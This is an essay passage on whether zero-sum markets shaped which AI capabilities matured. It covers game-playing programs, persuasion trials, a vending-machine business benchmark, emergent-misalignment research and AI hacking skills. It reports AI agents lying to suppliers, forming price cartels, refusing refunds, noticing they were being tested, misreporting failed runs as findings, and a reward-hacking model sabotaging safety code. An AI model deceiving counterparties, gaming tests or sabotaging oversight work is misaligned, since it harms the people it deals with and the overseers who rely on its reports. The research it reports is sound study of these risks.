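General-purpose AI would probably have learned to persuade and bargain without this money. General-purpose language models are good at both without any known training for either, and larger models tend to be more persuasive. Training a model specifically to persuade does make it more persuasive, though the gains have been larger for weak models than for strong ones. Expert poker play, by contrast, came from programs that could only play poker.

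A model has many chances to learn these skills in pre-training, because human writing is full of sales letters, court speeches and haggling. To continue an argument between two people convincingly, a model has to keep track of what each person knows and wants. A good tutor does the same with a pupil, so a school that buys a chatbot is paying for some of the same ability as an advertiser. If this explanation is right, ordinary models should become more persuasive as they become more capable, whereas if advertisers' money was essential, they should be poor persuaders until someone trains them to make sales or change minds.

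### Programs that beat people at games

In January 2017 Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, beat four professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. After 120,000 hands it was about $1.8 million ahead in play money. It worked in three stages:

1. Before the match, it played a simplified version of poker against itself. After each hand it calculated its regret for every action, meaning how much more that action would have earned than its current strategy. It then chose actions in proportion to their total regret. If raising would have earned 30 chips more, calling 10 more and folding less, it would raise three times in four and otherwise call.
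2. During a hand, it calculated a more detailed strategy for the rest of that hand, allowing for all the cards its opponent might hold.
3. Overnight, it prepared replies to bet sizes that its opponents had used often and that its plan didn't cover.

In a two-player zero-sum game, this kind of practice leads towards an equilibrium, a strategy that doesn't lose on average whatever the opponent does. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to choose at random. This breaks even on average against any opponent, so it gains nothing extra from one who always plays rock. Libratus therefore made little attempt to work out how individual opponents played.

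Pluribus, which Brown and Sandholm built with Facebook's AI laboratory in 2019, beat professionals at six-player poker. It looked a few moves ahead and considered that each player might continue in any of four styles, such as folding more often or raising more often. Computing its main strategy took eight days on one server and would have cost about $150 at cloud prices. Libratus had used far more computing, but on a publicly funded supercomputer, so neither program needed funding from a rich market.

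Cicero, which Meta announced in 2022, did model its opponents. It played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time. From the board and the conversation so far, Cicero predicted what each player would do. It then looked for the move with the highest value of

*expected score − λ × distance from human-like play*

where *λ* sets how closely it sticks to the habits of human players. A language model wrote messages to fit the chosen moves, and filters removed messages that made no sense or would have hurt its position. In 40 anonymous online games, Cicero scored more than twice the human average.

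Cicero's messages may not have been the main reason for its success. Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues ran two dozen further games in 2024 and found that Cicero outplayed people through tactics but struggled to deceive or persuade them. Advertising paid for the project, as it did for most of Meta's research, but Cicero learned from records of human games and did not need data on clicks.

None of the three programs could play a different game without new training, but their methods were easier to reuse. In 2018 Sandholm's company Strategy Robot won a Pentagon contract worth up to $10 million to apply similar methods to military planning.

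### Persuasion without special training

In a 2025 study by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, 900 Americans each debated a topic online for about ten minutes with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political party. With those facts, GPT-4 was more persuasive than the human debaters 64% of the time when the two differed in persuasiveness. Without them, it did about as well as the humans. The human debaters were ordinary participants with no special reason to win.

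In another 2025 experiment, with 1,242 participants, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet and human persuaders try to steer quiz-takers towards right or wrong answers. The humans earned a bonus for success, but quiz-takers still followed the model's suggestions 7.6 percentage points more often than the humans'.

General models can also persuade people of falsehoods. In *Import AI 440*, Clark describes a trial with about 1,000 Americans in which GPT-4o argued for or against a conspiracy theory. Belief rose by 13.7 points on average when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The standard model was about as effective as a version without its usual safeguards. Telling the model to use only true information greatly weakened its case for conspiracies but did little to weaken its case against them. The researchers tested only GPT-4o, so other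 models may be more or less willing to argue for falsehoods.

### Model size against persuasion training

These trials don't show whether persuasiveness comes from a model's general ability or from its later training. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested the two separately in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Almost 77,000 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models, usually for about nine minutes, while the model tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had no such conversation.

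To isolate size, the researchers took open models with between half a billion and 405 billion weights and trained them all on the same 100,000 ordinary conversations. Across these and the commercial models, persuasion rose with the computation used in pre-training:

*expected gain in points = 1.59 × log₁₀(new computation / old computation)*

Each tenfold increase in computation adds 1.59 points. Among the models with identical later training, it adds 1.83 points.

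The researchers then tried two kinds of persuasion training. In the first, models learned to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, but this made no clear difference to how persuasive they were. In the second, a reward model learned from 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move someone's opinion. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies for each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

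This second method added 2.32 points to two open Llama models, about as much as an 18-fold increase in computation would have added at the 1.83 rate. It raised the smaller, 8-billion-weight model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. It added only 0.63 points to leading commercial models, possibly because their drafts were too similar for choosing among them to help much.

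The cost in accuracy varied between methods:

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the computation | +1.59 points | Higher, when later training is the same |
| Imitating persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.26 points, possibly zero | +4.89 percentage points |
| Choosing the most persuasive draft (open models) | +2.32 points | −2.22 percentage points |
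| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 points | −12.53 percentage points |

The last row suggests that persuasiveness doesn't depend on size alone. Both versions of GPT-4o were probably about the same size, yet the newer one's gain in persuasiveness was larger than the gain estimated for a hundredfold increase in computation. OpenAI hasn't published enough about the newer version's training to explain this. The company may have improved GPT-4o's general usefulness, or users may have given higher approval ratings to persuasive answers without anyone aiming for persuasiveness.

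Models persuaded people mainly by supplying facts, or what looked like facts. Each extra checkable claim was associated with an increase in persuasion of about 0.3 points, and telling models to concentrate on information was the most effective of the eight instructions the researchers tried. That instruction also reduced the share of the newer GPT-4o's claims that were accurate to 62%, compared with 78% under the other instructions. But the false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to make things up, it made more false claims and was no more persuasive. Akbulut and colleagues similarly found that more manipulation didn't reliably change more minds.

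Personalising the arguments mattered much less, adding 0.43 points on average and never more than one point. This is hard to reconcile with Salvi and colleagues' result, though their trial was far smaller and its estimate much less precise. At least in political conversation, a model can persuade well without detailed information about the person it is talking to.

Hackenburg and colleagues' estimate for persuasion training is probably too low, because picking the best draft only yields arguments the chatbot would have written anyway. Reinforcement learning can produce new ones, as when the simulated Old Bailey prosecutor learned to invent confessions. The researchers estimated that combining the most effective options they had tested would move opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in an average condition. Almost 30% of the claims would then be inaccurate, compared with 16%. Real campaigns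 would struggle to match these effects, because few people choose to spend nine minutes discussing politics with a chatbot.

### A year with a vending machine

Businesses want AI agents that can bargain. In *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation by Andon Labs, a company that tests such agents, a model gets $500 and one simulated year to run a vending machine in San Francisco. The model finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and handles complaints. Some suppliers try to cheat it. The model's instructions state that only its final bank balance counts, so the test measures what a general model does when given that motive.

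Models have improved quickly. In the original *Vending-Bench* (2025), one run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed after about 18 simulated days. The model assumed goods had arrived when they hadn't, announced that it was closing the business, and then sent urgent complaints about the daily fee. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports five-figure balances for several models. The table shows these results alongside the models' conduct, including in group games where rival models ran machines at the same location.

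| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented rival quotes; proposed or joined price cartels in all six group games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals; refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers; rejected collusion about thirty times |

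In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a second supplier that it paid $1.00, a price its first supplier had refused. The second supplier matched the invented price. In *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, Сизов (2026) describes a group game in which GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to charge at least $2.15 for drinks and then charged $2.14 itself. Opus 5's water sales dropped to zero overnight. When Opus 5 matched the lower price, Sol asked the simulated management to punish it. Opus 5 also broke 11 truces and paid only $8.54 in refunds over six group games, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

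Anthropic sells no advertisements, yet its models invented quotes and formed cartels. This fits the view that such skills come with general ability, but doesn't prove it, because outsiders can't see what Anthropic trains its models on, which could include simulated businesses.

Models didn't need to be dishonest to succeed. GPT-6 Astra earned the most, and did so without lying. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 finished behind two rivals after being the only model to propose fixing prices. In further simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8. Restraint didn't guarantee success either, since Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier Claude models but performed worse.

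The simulation has two weaknesses as evidence about real markets. First, language models play the suppliers. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) notes that this makes results vary from run to run, and a bluff that works on a model might not work on an experienced wholesaler. Second, some models recognise the test. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a refund because the customers were simulated. Its successor, Fable 5.2, recalled details of the test from a paper, suspected that its customers' complaints were test questions, and bargained weakly. It came 12th, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026).

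How an agent bargains also depends on its instructions. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues at MIT held a competition in 2025 in which people wrote instructions for negotiating agents, and the agents then negotiated with each other more than 100,000 times. Warm agents tended to do well on every measure, while dominant ones were especially good at claiming a large share for themselves.

Models have done much worse with real customers. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each had $300 and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. None earned anything. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices for $12,431 of work it hadn't done, and Grok 4.5 sent unwanted emails to people who had been looking for jobs. For Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026, three leading models started 15 businesses. The rules gave each business $1,000 and 77 hours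 and banned unsolicited messages (Faisal, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, 2026). The businesses made 12 sales in total, and all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first with no sales and an average loss of $89. Three days is a short time to build a business, but the results suggest that changing people's opinions in a paid experiment is much easier than getting strangers to spend money.

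### Can competitive games teach mathematics?

Skills could also spread in the other direction, from contests to useful work. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained language models on three zero-sum games: noughts and crosses, a tiny version of poker with three cards, and a simple negotiation over resources. Each model played against a copy of itself. The winner received +1 and the loser −1, and the researchers adjusted each result before using it for training:

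*credit = result − average result for that game and that player's role*

The adjustment matters because whoever goes first in noughts and crosses has an advantage, so winning from that position deserves less credit. Without it, the models gradually stopped writing out their reasoning, and their scores fell.

The researchers then gave the models eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge that had not appeared in the training. The average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion weights, rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. Imitating 25,000 expert game transcripts raised it only to 39.7%. Habits such as working through a problem case by case appeared in both the games and the mathematics. Practice against a changing opponent seems to have mattered too, since models that trained against one fixed opponent learned to exploit its weaknesses and then improved little on the tests.

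The gains were much smaller for models that had already learned to follow instructions or reason. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 23.9% to 25.9%, and a Qwen model with earlier reasoning training rose from 60.4% to 61.8%. The games may therefore have brought out abilities that the base models already had. Rulin Shao and colleagues supported this explanation in 2025 when they found that even random rewards could greatly improve the mathematics scores of some Qwen models, but not of Llama models. However, Liu and colleagues found that training against an opponent that moved at random made their model worse.

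The game results favour the general-ability explanation. Against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model trained on all three games won an average of 59.5% of the time across six games, while an ordinary instruction-trained model with no game training won 57.6%. At the negotiation game, the ordinary model won 46.2% of the time and a model trained only on that game won 39.1%, so ordinary training can produce a better negotiator than brief training in negotiation. Instruction training is much more extensive than the 400 steps of game practice, so the comparison provides little evidence about which is more efficient.

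### Can narrow training spoil conduct elsewhere?

Training a model to behave badly on one task can make it behave badly on others. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied code with a security flaw and didn't mention it. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile, including claims that AI should enslave people. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment.

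Training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had requested it for teaching a security class. These comparisons suggest that the model had learned something about the kind of assistant that would hide a flaw from a user, and applied it in other conversations.

Edward Turner and colleagues later produced the effect more strongly with bad medical advice, reckless financial advice and dangerous sports tips, even in a model with half a billion weights. Researchers at OpenAI found that a few hundred good examples could largely undo it. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the effect varied widely between questions, and that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicted which questions would draw misaligned answers. They also tried different training schedules but found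 no strong case of a model that learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better elsewhere.

An Anthropic experiment from November 2025 comes closer to the training effect of a market. A model learned to cheat on programming tasks by passing the automatic tests without solving the problem. It then behaved badly in other settings and, when asked to work on code for safety research, tried to sabotage it 12% of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable removed most of this wider misbehavior, although the model still cheated. This matches Betley and colleagues' result with the security class.

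Nobody has shown that training a model on sales makes it misbehave on unrelated tasks, as training on flawed code did in Betley and colleagues' experiment. Their model was trained only on flawed code, whereas just 1% to 3% of the pitches in El and Zou's sales experiment were misleading. The prosecutor model that learned to invent evidence is more likely to show this effect, but Wei and colleagues tested it only on other persuasion tasks.

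### Which skills need their own training?

A model that can explain, plan and follow a conversation can already persuade and bluff, even if no customer asked its developer for those skills. Special training made a small free model as persuasive as a commercial one, so it matters most for buyers who can't afford a leading model.

Beating a particular opponent, however, can take practice against that opponent. Clark describes an experiment by the Japanese company Sakana in Core War, a game in which short programs try to crash each other inside a computer's memory. A program that a small OpenAI model wrote on its first attempt beat 1.7% of human-written programs. A set chosen from many attempts could beat 22.1% of them. When the researchers had the model repeatedly revise a program against each human-written one, the resulting specialists could beat 89.1%. The model's weights never changed,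 so the improvement came entirely from practice against known opponents.

Advertising and trading firms get this kind of specialisation by training models on private records of shoppers or prices. General-purpose models lack this data, and their trading results suggest that they can't make up for it by reasoning well.

A model's willingness to use a skill against someone seems to depend more on training than on ability. Opus 5 joined or proposed a cartel in every group game, but Opus 5.5, which Andon Labs tested about two months later, never did. Both models could bargain, and both lied to suppliers, so Anthropic had changed one kind of misconduct without removing the other.

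## Which capabilities matured first?

Adversarial AI capabilities matured no earlier than others, contrary to what the claim about early funding predicts. Click prediction and automated trading were widely used by the 2000s, but so was handwriting recognition. AI later reached expert level in coding and mathematics at about the same time as in persuasion, and before it did in negotiation. How easily people can check a system's work explains this order better than who funded the system, though not completely.

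### What the claim predicts

If early funding from relative-advantage markets determines which capabilities mature first, persuasion, exploitation and opponent modelling should reach a high level before productive skills such as translation, coding and mathematics. The systems best at these adversarial skills should also have been trained for advertisers, traders or similar buyers.

Several findings would count against the idea that early funding in zero-sum markets selects for adversarial capabilities. A productive skill might mature before an adversarial one, or at the same time. An adversarial skill might appear in models that no buyer in these markets paid to train, or stay weak despite plenty of funding. A single early success, such as click prediction, is only weak support, since some skill had to come first.

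The answer also depends on whether "mature" means that a capability works reliably, matches skilled people or has paying customers, since it can reach these points years apart. Google Translate had hundreds of millions of users before it came close to matching professional translators. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, when there was almost no market for superhuman chess.

### From clicks to proofs

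The dates in this table are approximate, and some depend on which test one accepts.

| Skill | Wide commercial use | Level with skilled people | Who paid at first | What trained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click prediction | 2000s | No useful comparison | Advertisers | Recorded clicks |
| Automated trading | 2000s | Faster from the start; forecasting skill mostly secret | Trading firms | Profit, plus rules that people wrote |
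| Image recognition | 1990s for cheques, 2010s for photographs | 2015, on one standard test | AT&T and universities, then Google and Facebook | Labels that people added |
| Translation | From 2006 | 2018 for some news articles (disputed) | Governments, then Google | Existing human translations |
| Games | Little | Chess 1997, Go 2016, poker 2017 | IBM, universities, Google | Wins and losses (in chess, mostly human rules) |
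| Conversation | 2022 | 2025, in short chats | Investors | Human writing, then people's ratings |
| Coding | 2022 | 2025–26, for well-defined tasks | Investors, software companies | Human code, then automatic tests |
| Mathematics | Little | 2025 for school contests, 2026 for research | Investors, Google | Human writing, then known answers and proof checkers |
| Persuasion | 2020s | 2026, in written conversation | Mostly investors | Mostly general training |
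| Negotiation | 2020s | 2026, roughly level with trained students | Mostly investors | Mostly general training |

The first two rows partly support the claim. Google began ranking advertisements partly by how often people clicked on them in 2002, and by most estimates, high-frequency traders took part in more than half of American share trading by 2009. But this early funding paid for better prediction and faster equipment rather than persuasion.

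Productive uses matured just as early. By the late 1990s, a neural network developed by Yann LeCun and colleagues at AT&T was reading about a tenth of the cheques written in the United States. It replaced typing by bank clerks, a task that involved no opponent.

Games fit the claim worst. They are almost purely competitive, and programs mastered several of them early, but no lucrative market was paying for better chess or Go programs.

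### Coding and mathematics

Both skills improved quickly after 2024. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) cites scores collected by Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress. Between June 2024 and December 2025, leading models' accuracy rose from 32% to 65% on a set of real software problems and from 1% to 41% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The FrontierMath scores exclude its hardest tier, on which a 2026 model scored 98%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

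Reliability came more slowly. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had an even chance of finishing software tasks that take people almost five hours. Bengio and colleagues estimated that AI agents could reliably complete tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier.

By autumn 2026, AI was also solving problems whose answers nobody knew. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that OpenAI released 377 results in October, most of them from a single prompt. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, after months of work with Claude. The same day, he and Tristan Buckmaster announced a result on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Williams (2026), in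 *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes it as stronger than the solution OpenAI had released in September.

The Riemann proof is 17 million lines long. Alpöge wrote it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it within a day. Two programs confirmed that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several others checked the reasoning.

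Nobody loses money when a proof succeeds, and few customers would buy one. AI companies do compete for the prestige, but their customers don't.

### Everyday professional work

Ordinary office work is a much larger market than mathematics, but AI has made less progress in it. In October 2026 Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded their work as it would an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

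The models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than on tasks that needed judgement. In one trial experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs gave no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models.

Newer models have narrowed the gap. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found in November that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Two Claude models matched the quality of a contractor's analysis of a data centre. But none of the six models met the standard for employees on any task. They tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt.

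Mollick (2026) rates the model higher in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, considering it almost as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. Either way, professional work matured later than mathematics despite having far more potential customers.

### Persuasion

In 2019 Project Debater, a system IBM had spent years building, lost a public debate to the debating champion Harish Natarajan. General-purpose models now do better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several of them with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation, but the models still moved opinions by 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale. The debaters were still 4.1 points behind after practising against the AI that had beaten them.

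The models lost their advantage when the researchers made them write as briefly and slowly as people. A model's normal reply was about 294 words and arrived almost at once, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. This result fits the earlier British trials, in which models persuaded people mainly by supplying information.

AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for Save the Children. But its effect on political opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

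In 2025, Chen and colleagues compared AI models with real campaign advertisements. On one immigration policy, support rose by 20 percentage points after a chat with a model and by 13.5 after a video. The comparison favors the models because the video lasted a minute at most, while the typical chat had seven turns. They attribute the models' success to general progress in AI. But general ability and persuasiveness are only loosely related, since Grok 4 was the least persuasive model in the study despite a high score on a broad test of expert knowledge.

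Outside such experiments, a chatbot can try to persuade someone only when a suitable topic comes up. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. After four weeks, some got a version that quietly argued against their view of a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the topic suited the conversation.

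Eight weeks of this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, whereas one openly persuasive conversation moved another group's by 0.36. Four in ten people in the first group never saw the policy mentioned, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to make it come up more. A shop might have more chances to persuade people, since they ask chatbots about products more often than about this policy.

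### Negotiation

Models are better at finding a deal than at getting the larger share of it. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had nine models negotiate supply contracts with each other in 9,840 simulations. The models reached agreement 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible joint profit, though they took about three rounds when theory predicts 1.25. The weakest models accepted contracts that lost one side money in 19.2% of cases, and the strongest never did.

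Greater ability didn't guarantee a larger share of the joint profit. Alibaba's best Qwen model kept only 27% when it sold to other companies' leading models. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar et al., 2026) suggests one possible reason. Models that were told what the other side wanted understood this early and accurately, but their opponent modelling didn't reliably get them a better deal.

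AI negotiators are about even with people. In *PieArena* (2026), students who had taken a semester-long negotiation course won 53.8% of the available value in a simulated hiring negotiation against GPT-5, which won 46.2%. The difference could be luck, since the sample was 40.

People may also bargain harder with a machine. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), players introduced as AI earned about 18% less per round than those introduced as human in the same groups. Companies use negotiating agents anyway. Walmart uses them for small contracts with thousands of suppliers.

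### Does easy checking explain the order?

Barnes's argument about quick practice suggests a rival explanation, which is that AI improves first wherever people can check success cheaply and often.

A check is less useful when luck affects the result. To have an 80% chance of telling a real advantage from luck, by the usual statistical standard, one needs about

*number of trials = 7.8 × (random variation / size of advantage)²*

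Suppose a trading program predicts correctly 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If a correct prediction counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the advantage over guessing is 0.01, so detecting that advantage takes about 20,000 independent trades. The next table applies similar calculations to other skills. The last two rows assume experiments as precise as those of Velez and colleagues.

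| Question | Evidence needed | Likely wait |
|---|---|---|
| Does this code pass its tests? | One run | Seconds to minutes |
| Is this Lean proof valid? | One run of a checker | Seconds to hours |
| Is a trading program right 51% of the time? | About 20,000 trades | Minutes to years |
| Does new wording raise clicks from 3.1% to 3.3%? | About 240,000 views | Minutes to days |
| Did one open conversation change opinions? | About 60 people | Hours |
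| Did eight weeks of quiet persuasion change opinions? | About 5,600 people | Eight weeks |

Clicks and trades are noisy, but large companies collect so many of them that the noise matters less. People's opinions right after a conversation are also fairly easy to measure, which may help explain why AI is already good at changing them. Lasting changes of belief are far harder to measure, and there is little evidence that AI is good at producing them.

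Easy checking and early money often go together, as they did in click prediction, so that case can't show which mattered more. Games are a better test because they had easy checks but little commercial demand, and AI mastered many of them early. AI still learns games quickly. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that within six months the best models went from struggling at the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of games at its basic difficulty. Advertising, by contrast, had plenty of money but no easy way to measure lasting persuasion, and it produced excellent predictions of clicks instead.

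Open-ended office work fits the explanation too, since no automatic test can check whether a research plan is sensible. Models can't yet replace such a test by grading their own work. Epoch AI found that they preferred their own output to better human work.

Easy checking can't fully explain which capabilities matured first, though. Programs that check proofs have existed since the 1960s, but AI wrote few interesting proofs until models had learned mathematics from human writing. Chatbots became popular in 2022 without any automatic test of a good conversation. It seems more likely that pre-training gives a model a start in every skill that people write about, and that easy checks determine how far later training can improve that skill.

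Negotiation is harder to explain. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) keeps binding offers separate from chat, so a computer can score each deal, yet models still bargain unevenly. One reason may be that the final result is a poor guide to how well a model negotiated. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) found failures that don't show up in such scores. In a real deal, a buyer also rarely learns how low the seller would have gone. Another possible reason is that developers have trained their models less on negotiation than on code.

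Coding and mathematics may also look further ahead than they are because of how researchers measure progress. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks tend to contain tasks that are easy to grade, so improvements elsewhere are easier to miss. This bias can't explain the Riemann proof, but it makes smaller differences between skills less certain.

### The hard case of cybersecurity

Breaking into computers is adversarial, and AI has become very good at some of the skills involved. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws. According to Bengio and colleagues, criminals and government-linked groups already use AI tools in real attacks.

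DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded this skill early. In 2016 it held a contest for programs that could find and fix software flaws without human help, with a first prize of $2 million. The winner, Mayhem, then entered a contest against human hackers and finished last. Expert-level performance came years later, in general-purpose models that were also learning to write software.

Coding and hacking overlap heavily. Programmers and attackers both have to find faults in software, and both can quickly see whether their repair or exploit worked. Software companies that pay for better coding models therefore also help fund better attacks, whether or not they want to. Coding probably accounts for most of the progress in attacks but not all of it, because developers also train and test models on security itself, though they don't publish how much.

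Cybersecurity is therefore evidence against the claim that early funding in zero-sum markets selects for adversarial capabilities. The underlying fear of dangerous capabilities still stands, because they can develop even if no early buyer wants to use them against anyone.

The same skill helps defenders. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how AI models found a series of bugs that year in the programs that check Lean proofs. Some people feared that an AI might exploit such a bug to pass off a false proof, although Breitner hadn't seen one try without being asked. The bugs encouraged Breitner to write a checker with a mathematical proof of its own reliability, and the Lean community used it on the Riemann proof.

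Attackers can also get these skills quickly. Mantell and Stewart report that the best downloadable model is about as good at cybersecurity as the best closed models were six or seven months earlier.

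## Can rules, taxes or competition change what gets built?

Governments and exchanges can change which skills are profitable. But the measure with the most evidence behind it, a redesign of stock markets, affects a race that uses little AI. Taxes on advertising would shrink the industry without making honest ads more profitable than misleading ones. Laws against manipulation and against shared pricing software address the problem more directly but leave large gaps. Competition among AI companies could give users better advice but also make the companies less careful.

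### Auctions that make a microsecond worthless

Traders race for outdated offers because exchanges process messages one at a time. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) proposes frequent batch auctions, in which exchanges collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then process them together at a single price.

In the earlier example, the first firm to reach a market maker's outdated offer of 1,000 shares at £10.01 made £20 by selling them at £10.03. In a batch auction, the market maker usually has time to withdraw the offer. A firm that is five microseconds faster than the market maker benefits only if the price moves when the firm still has time to submit an order but the market maker no longer has time to withdraw. With an auction every 100,000 microseconds, that is true of about one price move in 20,000. Even then, the shares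 go to the highest bidder and not the first, so several fast firms would bid the price up towards £10.03 and leave almost none of the £20.

Aldrich and López Vargas (2019), in *Experiments in high-frequency trading*, compared batch auctions with continuous trading in a laboratory market where participants could pay for a faster connection. Under batch auctions, participants spent less on speed and preyed on each other less, and trading was cheaper.

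The best evidence from a real exchange comes from Taiwan, which made the opposite change. The Taiwan Stock Exchange held an auction every five seconds until 23 March 2020, when it switched to continuous trading. *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) compared shares in 100 of the exchange's largest companies with similar shares in South Korea. It estimated market makers' losses to faster or better-informed traders from how far prices moved against the market makers in the 15 seconds after a trade. These losses rose by 36.4%. Investors' trading costs rose by only 5.1%, because the rest of what market makers charge, which covers their other costs and profits, fell. In the less frequently traded shares, the two effects cancelled out. The main comparison leaves out February to April because the switch coincided with the start of the pandemic.

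Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) reaches the opposite conclusion about the same switch, reporting narrower spreads and more than twice as many shares on offer. Citadel Securities is a market maker with an interest in continuous trading. Indriawan and colleagues found wider spreads and, if anything, slightly fewer shares on offer, though they counted only shares offered at the best price.

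Taiwan's auctions were also 50 times as long as the ones Budish and colleagues suggested, and length seems to matter. *Call auction frequency and market quality* (Twu and Wang, 2018) found that the market worked better when the exchange cut the interval from 25 seconds to five between 2010 and 2014. *The market quality effects of sub-second frequent batch auctions* (2023) found that when more trading moved into these shorter auctions, losses to faster or better-informed traders fell, but shares became harder to trade and prices less accurate.

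The exchange company Cboe launched such auctions in Europe in 2015 and in the United States in 2022, according to its *How Periodic Auctions Enhance Trading in Europe and the U.S* (2023). Cboe's *2025 U.S. Equities Year in Review* reports that trading in the American auctions doubled in 2025. The auctions are optional and run alongside continuous trading, where traders can still race. Exchanges have little reason to replace continuous trading, because they earn more when people trade more, and trading volume rose in Taiwan after it switched to continuous trading.

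If batch auctions did spread, firms would spend less on speed but would still compete to forecast prices, so they might put some of the savings into AI.

### Taxing advertisements

In 2019 the economist Paul Romer proposed taxing revenue from targeted digital ads, with higher rates for bigger companies, to push platforms towards subscriptions. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson proposed a 50% tax on a company's digital advertising revenue above $500 million a year. If that tax had applied to all of Meta's advertising revenue worldwide, the company would have owed about $31 billion for the third quarter of 2026, almost as much as it spent on capital investments.

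Existing taxes are much smaller. Austria has taxed large companies' online advertising revenue at 5% since 2020. Maryland passed a tax in 2021 with rates from 2.5% to 10%, depending on a company's worldwide revenue.

A tax of this kind weakens the financing effect. It leaves less advertising money for AI research of every kind, including research as general as the transformer, and it makes subscriptions more attractive relative to ads for a company like OpenAI that can choose between them. It doesn't change the training effect. In the earlier Instagram auction, the shoe ad beat the furniture ad by 20 cents to 15. After a 50% tax it still wins, by 10 cents to 7.5, and a model trained on clicks learns the same behavior as before. A tax that rose with the harm an ad did would change the order, but someone would have to measure how misleading each ad was.

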